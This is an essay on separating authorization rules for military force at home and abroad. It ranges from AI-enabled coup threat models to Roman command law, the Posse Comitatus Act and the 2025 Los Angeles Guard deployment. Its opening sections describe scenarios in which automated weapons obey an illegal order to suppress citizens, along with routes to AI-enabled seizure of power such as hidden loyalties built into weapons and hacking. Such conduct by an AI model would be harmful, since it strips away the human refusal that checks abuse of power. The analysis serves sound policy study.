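# Separate authorization rules for military force at home and abroad

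## The proposal to require many approvals only for force used at home

Most states have one set of rules for fighting foreign enemies and another for using force on people inside their own borders. An army at war acts on orders that pass quickly down a chain of command. Police usually need a judge's warrant to search a house, and soldiers usually need special legal authority to patrol their own country's streets. An authorization regime is a set of rules that determines who must approve a use of force, on what grounds, and who can review the decision. One regime covers external combat, which is force against a foreign enemy, normally outside the state's territory. The other covers domestic coercion, which is force or the threat of force that a state uses to suppress people within its territory or make them obey.

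This old division is now part of the debate over military AI. Some researchers fear that a leader with an automated army could seize power with hardly any human help, so they want several independent people to approve what such an army does. Critics reply that a state that waits for approvals will lose its wars. One proposal to address both concerns is to require the approvals only for force used at home and leave foreign war under fast command. Its success depends largely on how well states can separate the two kinds of force, which they were trying to do long before drones existed.

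### Soldiers who can refuse

A president who wants to clear a crowd or close a parliament needs people to do it, and they can refuse. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against a regime or a foreign occupier, or for secession. Among campaigns that met with a violent crackdown, defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large, systematic failures to carry out orders as defections. In an interview with Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth gave the often-cited example of Serbia in 2000, where the security forces' loyalty shifted just as Slobodan Milošević was claiming to have won that September's election.

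The figure needs some care because the data omit most campaigns that regimes crushed early. The data also treat each campaign as a single peak year, so they can't show how often soldiers defected because they could already see who was winning.

Soldiers can also refuse in milder ways than mutiny. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, distinguished several kinds of disloyalty that earlier work had grouped together. They found that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, open criticism and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and switching sides are more likely during violent campaigns. Shirking is easy to overlook, but a ruler who needs to act quickly can lose a great deal if a battalion delays its departure overnight.

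Many armies have obeyed orders to fire on their own people, so refusal was never guaranteed. But the possibility of refusal made every such order risky, and it gave rulers a reason to keep a fair number of armed people content.

### What automation changes

Human Rights Watch raised an early version of this concern in *Losing Humanity* (2012), warning that robots without emotions would let dictators crack down "without fear their troops would turn on them". Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the fullest statement in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. It argues that if machines could do all the work of those people, whoever decides what the machines obey would also decide how many people a ruler still needs, possibly almost none.

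Forethought's military scenario describes how this might happen without anyone planning a coup. As tension with a rival rises, an army buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, who is the lawful commander-in-chief, presses for the robots to follow presidential orders. In the rush, the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots later receive an illegal order and carry it out.

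Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and Forethought recommends that they do. But today's military systems follow instructions and leave questions of legality to their human operators, and generals may not want a weapon that can refuse orders on constitutional grounds during a crisis. Automation therefore removes the possibility of refusal unless someone deliberately builds it in. The argument concerns machines that can fully replace soldiers, which are well beyond the drones that armies had when the report appeared. Forethought's later post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* extends the concern to the rest of the state, arguing that once AI also does the work of officials, nobody will remain to "refuse or slow-roll" a bad order, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024.

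### The distributed veto

If soldiers will no longer be the ones to refuse orders, the law could give that role to others. A distributed veto allows force only if several independent people or bodies all approve, so any one of them can stop it. Forethought sketches a version for large groups of autonomous weapons. Several people would have to approve an order before it took effect, bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to block unlawful orders.

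Suppose a president orders two hundred armed drones to clear a square of protesters. Under the rule, the drones will not launch unless the defense minister, the most senior general and a judge all agree, so the judge can stop the launch by refusing.

The protection this rule offers depends on whether the approvers decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three would refuse an unlawful order with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If they always decide alike, perhaps because the same president picked them for loyalty, the chance is only 30 percent, and two of the approvals add no protection. Requiring three approvals would also delay some lawful orders in wartime. If each approver is out of reach 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 14 percent of lawful orders would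 be delayed.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests a related idea in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*: a legal review panel or the courts could hold an off switch for fully autonomous weapons. Under a veto, an operation cannot start without the judge, but under an off switch it continues even if the judge is asleep or held captive. An off switch therefore causes less delay, but it also gives a plotter a good reason to detain the judge first.

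### The machine-speed objection

Critics say that a state which needs many approvals will lose to a state which does not. They argue that machines can find and strike targets faster than a committee can read a message, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes commanders already under pressure to hand over more decisions because they struggle to keep pace. An enemy can also jam the link that carries an approval, while a fully autonomous weapon needs no link, as the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position on Autonomous Weapons* points out. Competition between states can also make passing up a faster system look irresponsible, a pressure that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats as close to irresistible. The US Department of War (2026) adopted much of this outlook in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a January memorandum that tells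 the armed forces "speed wins" and orders work on AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to executing a strike.

The objection is very strong for shooting down incoming missiles, where seconds count, but much weaker for launching an offensive, which takes days to prepare and which approvers could authorize in advance. The memorandum is also mainly about how fast the department buys and fields AI, so it is better evidence of official attitudes than of how much human approval slows forces in battle. Still, few governments would accept a rule that might lose them a war, so a workable proposal needs some answer to the objection.

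### The domestic-only reply

One possible answer is arms control, with each country insisting that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their weapons. This requires the adversaries' agreement and a way to check that they comply. The domestic-only reply requires neither, because it would apply a distributed veto only to domestic coercion, so that the veto creates no disadvantage in foreign war.

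Amodei gives the clearest recent statement of the split. He sees a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine as his example, but no justification for using them against Americans. He would ban them at home, including in law enforcement. Under a similar proposal from Forethought, which it labels more speculative, AI weapons could never fire on domestic citizens, and only human soldiers could put down a human insurrection. Both proposals go further than a veto, since no number of approvals could authorize what they ban. But they rest on the same asymmetry between force at home and abroad. A government facing a crowd seldom has to act as fast as enemy machines, so waiting an hour for a judge's decision will rarely make it lose control of the country.

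People who worry about coups also have a practical reason to like the reply. Forethought grants in a footnote to its policy post that protecting a democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition, and it favors safeguards that only slightly reduce military capability. Amodei likewise wrote in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, though he judged the AI of early 2026 too unreliable to run them.

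According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army. Requiring many approvals only for force used at home would still let a handful of people operate that army abroad, so the proposal relies on the army never being used at home.

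### Five premises

The reply needs all of the following to be true, or close to it.

1. The line between domestic and external force can be drawn. Someone must be able to look at an operation, ideally before it starts, and tell which authorization regime applies.

2. Those in power will respect the line or can be made to. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could strip away many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It hopes that many would-be usurpers are opportunists, who act only if the means are already at hand.

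3. Force built for abroad cannot quickly be turned inward. Retasking means giving a force or weapon system built for one mission a different one, by order, by relocation or by a change of software. It is easiest with dual-use systems, which work both in foreign war and in domestic coercion without major change. Forethought itself warns that what a machine is for matters less than what it can do.

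4. A veto at home blocks the main routes to seizing power. Forethought offers distributed control as the remedy for one route, a command structure that gives a single person too much say. It lists others, among them hidden loyalties that a developer builds into the weapons, hacking, a privately built robot force, and the slower business of hollowing out a democracy from inside.

5. The veto costs little in national defense. This is less obvious than it sounds, because enemies sometimes attack on home soil. Forethought's hard line makes an exception for foreign invaders, and then somebody has to decide who counts as one.

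The reply depends most on the claim about retasking. If a commander can bring the foreign force home in an afternoon and use it against the capital, a plotter already has an army that never required the judge's consent, and a strict veto over the domestic police would add little. Physical obstacles to retasking would matter less if leaders could be trusted to obey the law, but a safeguard against coups can hardly assume that.

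### Four ways to draw the line

Laws and proposals that separate domestic from external force use four main tests. They classify force by place (where it is used), person (whom it is used against, for instance a citizen or a foreigner), function (what it is for, such as enforcing the law or defeating an enemy), or institution (which body uses it). In ordinary cases the tests agree. For example, all four classify an army shelling enemy troops overseas as external and police arresting a local burglar as domestic.

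The distinction between force used at home and force used abroad quickly becomes unclear in borderline cases. For example, a soldier standing a hundred meters inside the border might detain a foreigner who has just crossed without papers.

| Test | What it looks at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The soldier is on national territory | Domestic |
| Person | The detainee is a foreigner | External |
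| Function | Detaining someone for illegal entry is police work | Domestic |
| Institution | The soldier belongs to the army | External |

The veto applies under two of the four tests. If the soldier were a border police officer, three tests would count the arrest as domestic. If the detainee turned out to be a citizen who had lost a passport on a hike, the test by person would give the opposite result, but the soldier could not have known that when making the arrest. Each test can also be evaded in its own way. Under a test by institution, a leader can give the job to a different agency, and under a test by function, a leader can call a riot a war.

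The existing proposals mix tests by person, place and function without choosing among them. Forethought's hard line protects "domestic citizens", which is a test by person. The explanation that follows would allow the weapons only in foreign countries, or at home against foreign invaders and AI systems, which is mostly a test by place. A foreign student at a protest in the capital would be unprotected under the first wording, because she is not a citizen, but protected under the second, because she is neither abroad nor an invader. A citizen living overseas would be protected only under the first. Within a few lines, Amodei moves from "domestic use" (place) to use "against Americans" (person) to law enforcement (function).

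This looseness is forgivable in a short policy proposal, but in a statute it would leave a great deal to whoever decides which authorization rules apply to an operation. If that person is the president, whom the veto is meant to restrain, the president can escape the veto by announcing that the people in the square are foreign agents.

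## Separation by place: the Roman boundary between command abroad and authority in the city

The Roman Republic, which by tradition began in 509 BC, distinguished authority *domi*, "at home", from authority *militiae*, "in the field", and its leaders had far more power in the field. On the usual account, the two spheres met at the pomerium, a sacred boundary around the city that roughly followed the old wall. Koortbojian (2020), in *Crossing the Pomerium*, stresses that the pomerium was a legal and religious idea, not a physical barrier. Nobody wrote down the whole system. According to Brennan (2014), in *Power and Process under the Republican "Constitution"*, leading senators knew that a written constitution would reduce their influence, so the rules remained a mixture of statute, precedent and custom.

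### What changed at the line

Citizens elected two consuls each year to lead both the government and the armies. The consuls held imperium, the power of command that had once belonged to the kings. On campaign, a consul could have a soldier flogged or beheaded on his own judgment. In the city, a citizen who faced such a sentence could appeal to the people, a right called *provocatio*. The consul's attendants carried bundles of rods with an axe bound into them. Mommsen's influential nineteenth-century *The History of Rome* explains that they laid the axes aside as a token of the right of appeal when the consul acted as a judge and not as a general. This right extended a mile past the pomerium, the city's sacred boundary.

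Rome also had something close to a distributed veto. Either consul could block the other, and from the 490s BC the tribunes, officials who protected the common people, could veto the act of any regular magistrate. But Brennan notes that the tribunes had this power only in Rome itself. According to Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), a tribune who marched out with the army came under the consul's orders. The Republic therefore used a version of the domestic-only reply for centuries. The match isn't exact, because the consul could go ahead unless a tribune objected, which is closer to the off switch that Amodei suggests.

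A serving consul who came back across the pomerium, Rome's city boundary, had to renew his military command before he could use it again. A general whose command had been extended past his year of office lost it for good when he crossed. Cicero used this rule against Gaius Verres, a governor of Sicily. Verres had formally left for his province but kept returning to Rome at night to see his mistress, and Cicero implied that these visits spoiled whatever good he did as governor.

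The triumph, a victory parade through the city, was an authorized exception. If the Senate voted for it and the people ratified the vote, a general could enter by a special gate and keep his military command inside the city for one day. Some generals waited outside for years, in one case almost five, hoping for that vote. Each exception covered only one general and one route, and those who granted it were the ones an armed general would have threatened.

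Romans applied the same principle to meetings. Gellius records in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927) that one of the voting assemblies, which was organized like an army, met on the Field of Mars, outside the pomerium, because nobody could lawfully summon the army within the city. Livy describes two consuls who convened the senators on that field among the troops. The senators protested, taking this as an attempt to frighten them, and the consuls moved the meeting elsewhere.

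Officials could evade a rule that applied only in and near the city by moving the people out of its reach. In Livy's account of 460 BC, a rumor spread that the consuls would march the citizens out as soldiers and hold an assembly at Lake Regillus, well past the one-mile limit. Nobody could appeal there, so everyone would vote as the consuls wished, and the assembly could repeal the tribunes' measures. Livy wrote more than four centuries later and his early history is unreliable, so the plan may never have existed. Still, the story shows that his contemporaries understood the loophole.

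### One power or two

Historians disagree about what a consul gave up at the boundary. Mommsen thought he gave up nothing, because he held a single imperium that statute limited in the city and left free in the field: "in the former the law ruled, in the latter the axe". Fred Drogula's *Commanders and Command in the Roman Republic and Early Empire* (2015) argues instead that magistrates in the city used *potestas*, the ordinary authority of their office, and that imperium was a military power they normally used only outside it. A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review found this plausible but warned that the evidence for the earliest period is too thin for firm conclusions. Brennan stays closer to Mommsen and describes consuls using their superior imperium to overrule praetors, the next rank of magistrate, in the city's courts. Drogula could presumably describe the same acts as *potestas*,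 which is partly why the dispute is hard to settle.

The difference matters for designing safeguards. In Mommsen's account, a consul in the city already held the full power of command and the law held part of it back, so suspending the law was enough to restore it. In Drogula's, the consul had no military command in the city until somebody granted it. A modern equivalent is the choice between a drone that can fire anywhere unless a rule blocks it and one that cannot fire at home until it receives something it lacks. The second is safer if a rule lapses or somebody deletes it. But Drogula also lists occasions when Romans allowed imperium in the city, including triumphs, dictatorships and emergency decrees, so even in his account the safeguard depended on who could grant command.

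Daniel Emmelius doubts that the pomerium marked the boundary between command abroad and authority in the city. According to Froehlich's (2022) review of *Das Pomerium. Geschriebene Grenze des antiken Rom*, Emmelius analyzed the thirty or so ancient passages that bear on the pomerium and found that Romans had no single idea of what it was. Some writers meant a line, others a strip of land or the whole area of the city. The common belief that military command was forbidden inside it rests on one passage that does not support a general rule. Emmelius thinks the vagueness did little harm because the pomerium had no practical function as a border. If he is right, the Republic kept the two spheres apart for centuries without an agreed line between them, which leaves no clear line for others to copy.

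Koortbojian treats the pomerium as the division but rejects the idea that troops never entered the city. War sometimes reached Rome, as in 211 BC, when the Carthaginian general Hannibal camped three miles away. Quintus Fulvius Flaccus marched there from the siege of Capua with 16,000 men, a figure from Dickinson College Commentaries' *Hannibal in Italy, 214–210 BCE*. Flaccus would have lost his command on entering the city, so the Senate temporarily made it equal to the consuls'. Hannibal withdrew, and Flaccus went back to Capua. Rome might have fallen if the rule had kept commanders out in all circumstances, and the Senate's exception worked because Flaccus left when the danger had passed.

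For other emergencies Rome could appoint a dictator, a single magistrate who held command for up to six months and against whom citizens had no right of appeal. The Republic thus had a lawful way to suspend its own protections long before anyone abused it on a large scale. This power was tolerable mainly because of the time limit.

### From exception to exemption

The Senate's emergency decree had no such limit. The Senate first used it in 121 BC against the reformer Gaius Gracchus, a former tribune whose armed supporters had occupied one of Rome's hills. It instructed the consul Lucius Opimius to see that the state came to no harm. Opimius took this as permission to kill citizens without trial or appeal, and his force included foreign troops, archers from Crete. The biographer Plutarch put the dead at three thousand. The decree's defenders claimed that it lawfully suspended the rule, but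 Romans never agreed on whether it did. A tribune prosecuted Opimius the next year, and the people acquitted him. Cicero, who as consul executed five conspirators under a similar decree in 63 BC, went into exile for it five years later.

The Senate's decree set no end date and listed no permitted acts, and the consul who benefited from it decided how much force the danger justified. The Senate had approved only an aim, which in practice left one person with the power to classify citizens as enemies.

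In 88 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla broke the rule. He was consul and was about to lead an army to a lucrative war in the East when a tribune had the people transfer the command to his rival Gaius Marius. Sulla marched on Rome with six legions and took the city by force. The historian Appian says that all his senior officers except one left him because they would not lead an army against their own country. The soldiers stayed because they feared that Marius would take other men to the East and that they would miss the plunder.

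Sulla became dictator a few years later and enlarged the pomerium, the subject of the thesis *An intangible border*. He also wrote many old customs about commanders into law. A law from about 100 BC already barred a general from leading an army out of his assigned province without the Senate's consent, and Sulla's treason law of 81 BC added rules about when he had to leave the province. According to Brennan, such legislation grew steadily, but commanders were very good at finding loopholes. During the same decades, generals stopped obeying the most important of these rules.

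Julius Caesar broke the rule in January 49 BC. The Senate had passed its emergency decree against him a few days earlier, and he responded by leading a legion across the Rubicon, the river that separated his province from Italy. This border was far north of the pomerium, but crossing it under arms was just as illegal, and within months he controlled Rome. The lapse of command may have helped cause the war. Caesar wanted to stand for consul without first giving up his army, because a general who came home as a private citizen could be prosecuted, though historians dispute how much that fear influenced him. He later ruled as dictator and, as Koortbojian recounts, allowed a statue of himself in armor in his own forum, inside the pomerium.

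Once Julius Caesar's heir Octavian, later called Augustus, had won the civil wars, he did not need to break the rule. According to the historian Cassius Dio, in 23 BC the Senate gave him a command that did not end when he crossed the pomerium and never needed renewal. Koortbojian's *Crossing the Pomerium* dates the change earlier. According to a review by Stevens (2021), it argues that Octavian's command of 43 BC already applied both in the city and abroad. Either way, the authorities changed the rule to exempt the man it was most needed to restrain, while other generals still lost their command at the boundary. Augustus also received the powers of a tribune for life, which made him the chief holder of the domestic veto.

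Augustus also kept a standing force close by. The Praetorian Guard had three units in Rome and the rest in nearby towns until Sejanus, its commander under Augustus's successor Tiberius, brought them together in one camp on the edge of the city. Permanent troops at the capital, which would have looked like the start of a coup under the Republic, became routine under the emperors. In AD 41 officers of the Guard murdered the emperor Caligula, and other guardsmen hailed his uncle Claudius as emperor while the Senate was still debating whether to restore the Republic. Some later states instead required special approval before troops could move into the capital.

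### Why the rule held so long

Sulla marched on Rome more than four hundred years after the traditional founding of the Republic. One explanation for the long interval is that the army changed. Until 146 BC the Senate tried to replace generals every year where it could, so commands were short. The soldiers were citizens with some property, who had farms to go back to and votes in the city their general would have attacked. Later commands lasted longer, and in 107 BC Marius took volunteers who owned nothing and depended on their general for a living.

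Long commands only partly explain why Roman soldiers followed a general against the city. Scipio Africanus led armies for most of the years from 210 to 201 BC, defeated Hannibal, and then came home and gave up his command. Sulla had led his men for only a year or two when they followed him into Rome in 88 BC. What the soldiers stood to gain explains their choice much better, although historians disagree about how far recruitment had changed by then.

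Romans themselves preferred to explain compliance by respect for the rule. Livy remarks that an early law protecting the right of appeal set no penalty and merely called a violation a "wicked act". He believed that the men of that time had enough sense of shame for this to work. He was writing after decades of civil war and liked to contrast the ancestors with his own age, so his word alone is weak evidence. A case from 171 BC is better evidence. The consul Gaius Cassius Longinus marched out of his province to attack Macedonia, a war assigned to someone else, but turned back when the Senate sent three envoys of no great distinction. By contrast, when the Senate sent two praetors to stop Sulla in 88 BC, his soldiers broke the praetors' rods of office and tore off their robes.

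The consul may have turned back in 171 BC out of respect, fear of a trial at home, or doubt that his men would follow him against the Senate's wishes. Fear of immediate defeat does not explain it, since the envoys had no force comparable to his. The three possible motives are hard to distinguish, because a general who expects his men to refuse an order has little reason to give it.

If soldiers' interests kept generals out of Rome, an automated force would remove that protection, because it would have no farms or votes. A plotter would not need to promise it plunder, as Sulla promised his soldiers. Commands could still be kept short, for example with access codes that expire every year, but this would protect less than it did in Rome. A Roman general needed time to win his men's loyalty, but machines that obey whoever holds the codes would obey a new commander on the first day.

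If the Roman rule held because people respected it, that respect would now have to come from the few people who still give orders. Nearly all of Sulla's senior officers left him and he still took the city, and a commander of machines could lose every officer and still have a working army. Engineers could instead try to build the Roman lapse of command into the weapons, so that a general's codes stop working at the border whether or not anyone respects the rule. This would have stopped Sulla if he could not change the software, but not Augustus, because the Senate voted him an exemption.

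## Separation by function: the Posse Comitatus Act and its exceptions

In May 1878 William Kimmel, a congressman from Maryland, cited Roman history, among other precedents, to argue that the United States Army should stay out of law enforcement. His bill became the Posse Comitatus Act, which makes it a crime to use the armed forces to execute the laws unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Unlike the Roman boundary, which ran around a city, the Act restricts what soldiers do. They may live and train in any American town, but they may not police it without such permission.

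### What the Act forbids

Judge Charles Breyer recounts the Act's origin in *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), his ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on that summer's deployment of troops to Los Angeles. After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the South and enforced federal law, including the voting rights of former slaves. During the 1876 presidential election, they stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana. The Republican, Rutherford Hayes, won narrowly after disputed results in those three states, and Southern Democrats pressed to have the troops removed. Breyer grants that high principle was probably not their main motive, and that the debate over the Act was largely about Black voting rights. The Act, which now shields citizens from the army, therefore began partly as a way to end the army's protection of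 Black voters.

Kimmel gave a more principled reason. Sheriffs, marshals and tax collectors had been calling on nearby troops for help, and he thought a president could make some "political miscreant" an assistant tax collector, put reluctant commanders at that person's disposal, provoke resistance, and then "in the name of order substitute his will for law". Forethought has a similar worry about a president with a robot army.

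A posse comitatus, Latin for "power of the county", was the group of residents whom a sheriff could summon to help keep the peace. The Act punishes anyone who willfully uses any part of the armed services it lists "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws". The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Since a 2021 amendment, the Act has listed the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. Before that it listed only the Army and the Air Force, but regulations and other statutes applied the same rule to the Navy and Marines. The Coast Guard is exempt because Congress gave it police powers.

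The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018) adds two limits. The Act probably applies only within the United States, and it does not cover what the armed forces do for a military purpose. Whether the Act applies therefore depends mainly on what the troops are doing, but also on which service they belong to, since it binds only the listed services, and probably on where they are. It does not depend on the citizenship of the person affected.

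### What counts as executing the laws

Soldiers help the police in many small ways, and courts use three overlapping tests to decide when that help becomes law enforcement. The military violates the Act if it takes a direct, active part in executing the laws, if its involvement "pervades" the work of civilian officers, or if it exercises "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory" power over civilians. Under the third test, soldiers may not give civilians orders, forbid them things or force them to comply.

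The cases that Breyer reviewed show that military help to law enforcement is generally lawful when it is passive or isolated, but not when it is active or systematic. Courts found no violation when the Navy held and transported a prisoner for the FBI, when the Air Force passed on information about an unidentified aircraft, or when a single Army officer took part in a drug investigation. They found a violation in *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), in which a Navy investigator searched for people who shared child pornography and supplied the evidence for a search warrant. Breyer also counts the military's part in a ten-week standoff at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, as a violation.

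The Congressional Research Service knew of only a handful of prosecutions under the Act in 140 years and concluded that compliance ordinarily comes from "military self-restraint". One reason prosecutions are rare is that the prosecutors work for the president, who may have ordered the violation and can pardon anyone they convict. The Act gives victims no right to sue for damages. In the Los Angeles case, the government argued that prosecution was the only way to enforce the Act, which would have left the executive branch to enforce it against itself.

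### Lawful exceptions and other routes

A president who wants troops to deal with civilians at home has several possible routes.

- Under section 251 of the Insurrection Act, the president may help a state put down an insurrection against its own government if the state's legislature asks, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet.
- Section 252 needs no request. The president may use troops whenever he "considers" that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the ordinary work of the courts.
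- Section 253 covers violence or conspiracy that deprives people of constitutional rights which their state cannot or will not protect. A second branch covers anything of the kind that "opposes or obstructs" the execution of federal law.
- Narrower statutes allow troops to remove trespassers from national parks, clear intruders from tribal land or enforce quarantines. Others let the military lend police information and equipment.
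- Presidents have claimed an inherent constitutional power to protect federal property, personnel and functions with soldiers, even where no statute provides for it.
- The National Guard, the part-time force that each state maintains, can police while it remains under its governor's command, even when the federal government pays for the mission.

The remaining sections of the Insurrection Act are section 254, which requires a proclamation ordering the insurgents to go home, and section 255, which extends the law to Guam and the US Virgin Islands.

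Whether the Posse Comitatus Act applies to the National Guard depends on the Guard's legal status, which *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement* (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026) divides into three kinds. On state active duty, Guard members work for the governor under state law. Under Title 32 of the US Code, they still answer to the governor but carry out federal missions at federal expense. The Act applies in neither case. Under Title 10, they come under the secretary of defense, and the Act applies to them as it does to other soldiers. A change in legal status can therefore make it illegal for the same Guard members to continue the same street patrol.

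Only a state's request under section 251 and the use of Guard troops under state command require consent from outside the federal government. A governor's consent is a weak check if any state's governor can give it. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Tells Trump California National Guard Members Are No Longer His* mentions that Guard members from other states have served in Washington, D.C. The District has no governor, and its own Guard always answers to the president.

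Under a 1792 law, the president could call out the militia against resistance to federal law only after a Supreme Court justice or a district judge had notified him that the courts and marshals could not cope, which gave judges something close to a veto. George Washington followed this procedure in 1794 during the Whiskey Rebellion, a violent revolt against a liquor tax in Pennsylvania. Some fifteen thousand militiamen mobilized quickly, so the judge's role does not seem to have delayed him much. Congress nevertheless dropped the requirement in 1795, and in 1807 it let presidents use the regular Army and Navy in the same situations. In 1827, 35 years after the original law, the Supreme Court ruled that the president decides, at least in the first instance, whether an emergency exists.

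Breyer describes the Insurrection Act as having "meaningful guardrails" because a state must ask for help, a court must be involved, or local officials must have failed. This seems too generous. His summary of section 253 leaves out the second branch, which doesn't require the state to have failed, and he notes that section 252 no longer requires a judge's finding. A court might still insist on one of these limits, but the text leaves most of the decision to the president, whom a coup safeguard is supposed to restrain.

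### Los Angeles, June 2025

Federalization, which places a state's National Guard under the president's command, has its own statute, section 12406 of Title 10. It allows the president to call up the Guard when there is a foreign invasion or rebellion, when there is danger of either, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". The orders are supposed to go through the state's governor, but in practice this has not given governors a veto.

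On June 6, 2025, immigration officers began raids in Los Angeles, and protests followed. Some protesters threw concrete and bottles at federal officers, and others tried to ram a garage gate with dumpsters. Breyer found that local police kept control. On June 7, President Donald Trump federalized members of the California National Guard against the wishes of Governor Gavin Newsom. No president had done this without a governor's permission since 1965, according to ABC7 News' *Appeals court lets Trump keep control of National Guard in LA* (2025). The deployment soon grew to 4,000 Guard members and about 700 Marines. Trump relied on section 12406 and did not invoke the Insurrection Act.

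The Army knew that Guard members would lose the ability to enforce the law once they were in federal service. A senior official warned of this at a briefing that day, and everybody present agreed. The task force's training slides listed twelve forbidden functions. The Department of Defense then told the task force, at first only orally, that four of the twelve were allowed: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. These four supposedly fell under the president's power to protect federal property and personnel.

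On June 10 someone at U.S. Army North, the headquarters responsible for the task force, emailed federal agencies advice on wording their requests for troops. They should write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". If an activity could not be converted into a protection term, the sender wrote, "then we cannot perform it". A test based on function depends on honest descriptions of the activity, and here the people it restrained were coaching each other on what to write.

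The missions spread, and through mid-July troops accompanied about three quarters of the immigration agency's operations in the area. In Mecca, some 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, more than 300 troops supported about 200 agents in a drug raid on a marijuana farm, although nobody had identified a specific threat there. In Carpinteria, troops blocked a road because using agents to do it would have slowed the raid.

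Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the task force, objected to a plan to march agents through MacArthur Park on Father's Day with military vehicles in support. A Homeland Security official questioned his loyalty to the country. The operation went ahead on July 7 in a changed form, with about 80 troops, after Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth approved it. Sherman's objection, which delayed the operation by a few weeks, was the mild kind of resistance that Dahl and colleagues call shirking or open criticism. But none of the soldiers is known to have reported a violation, although they had been trained to do so.

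On September 2, after a three-day trial, Breyer ruled that the government had willfully violated the Act. He rejected the argument that section 12406 was an exception to the Act, because that would let a president call up the Guard and use it as a police force without meeting the conditions of the Insurrection Act. But he found that guarding federal buildings was lawful on the evidence he had, and that a Marine who put a veteran in flexible handcuffs for about 25 minutes outside a federal building had not violated the Act, because the incident was isolated. His order covered only California and did not require the remaining 300 troops to leave. It bound Hegseth and his department but not Trump, because a court may lack the power to issue such an order against a president.

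### Trump v. Illinois

A separate challenge over Chicago reached the Supreme Court first. On December 23, 2025, the court refused, 6 to 3, to let Trump deploy the federalized Guard there while the case continued. *Trump v. Illinois*, a Just Security analysis by a critic of the deployments, explains the court's reasoning, which depended on a phrase that both sides had misread.

Illinois and the administration had both assumed that "regular forces" meant civilian officers, which would let the president call up the Guard when federal agents were unable to cope. Six justices concluded that the phrase means the active-duty armed forces, so a president must consider professional soldiers before local part-timers. That requirement sounds backward today, but it made more sense in 1908, when Congress enacted the provision and many people thought the state militias badly led and prone to bloodshed.

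Five of the six justices then reasoned that if a president must be unable to execute the laws with the military, the provision probably applies only where the military could lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids the military to do so without an express exception, and Trump had not invoked a statute that supplies one. His lawyers relied instead on the inherent power to protect federal property and personnel, and said that such protection does not amount to executing the laws. On the five justices' reasoning, a statute for executing the laws cannot authorize that protection if it is not law enforcement, and the Posse Comitatus Act forbids the military to provide it if it is.

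Justice Brett Kavanaugh, the sixth vote, would have decided the case on a narrower ground. He thought Trump had not yet determined that the military was unable to do the job, which a new presidential finding could remedy. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented. They accepted nearly all of the administration's arguments, including its claim of inherent power, and doubted that a statute could limit a power that comes from the Constitution. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately. He would have sided with the government on the limited record, but he wanted fuller argument on when, if ever, the Constitution permits professional soldiers to enforce the law at home, so his vote is poor evidence that he favors broad presidential power.

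The decision closed the legal route that Trump had used in three states, but it did not affect the Insurrection Act. It may push a president toward that law, which allows the use of regular troops as well as the Guard. Just Security argues that the administration would have trouble changing course, since its own lawyers told the court that active-duty troops are trained to destroy an enemy and would make things worse in Chicago. Reversing that position would be embarrassing in court, but that presumably would not stop a president determined to stay in power.

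### How long the troops stayed

Breyer first ordered the return of the California Guard five days after Trump had taken control of it. The table follows what happened next.

| Date | Decision | What happened to the troops |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Breyer finds the federalization unlawful and orders the Guard's return to the governor | The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, pauses the order and they stay |
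| June 19, 2025 | A Ninth Circuit panel suspends the order, 3 to 0, until it can decide the appeal | They stay |
| September 2, 2025 | Breyer finds violations of the Posse Comitatus Act after a trial | About 300 stay |
| October 22, 2025 | The Ninth Circuit declines to rehear the June 19 decision with more judges | They stay |
| December 10, 2025 | Breyer again orders the Guard's return | The government still has control when the Supreme Court rules |
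| December 23, 2025 | The Supreme Court rules against Trump in the Illinois case, 6 to 3 | Trump announces a withdrawal from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland |
| October 23, 2026 | The Ninth Circuit rules against the Los Angeles federalization, 2 to 1 | The deployment had already ended |

Only the September ruling followed a trial, and the government's appeal was still pending in December 2025. The other rulings were preliminary, so the judges decided who would probably win and what should happen in the meantime. Even *Trump v. Illinois* holds only that the president likely lacked authority.

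The June 2025 panel rejected the claim that courts could not review the president's decision at all, but it believed that precedent required a "highly deferential" review (quoted in Reason 2025). Breyer warned that, under such deference, a president could collect anecdotes about faulty voting machines, claim in good faith to be unable to execute the election laws, and call up the Guard.

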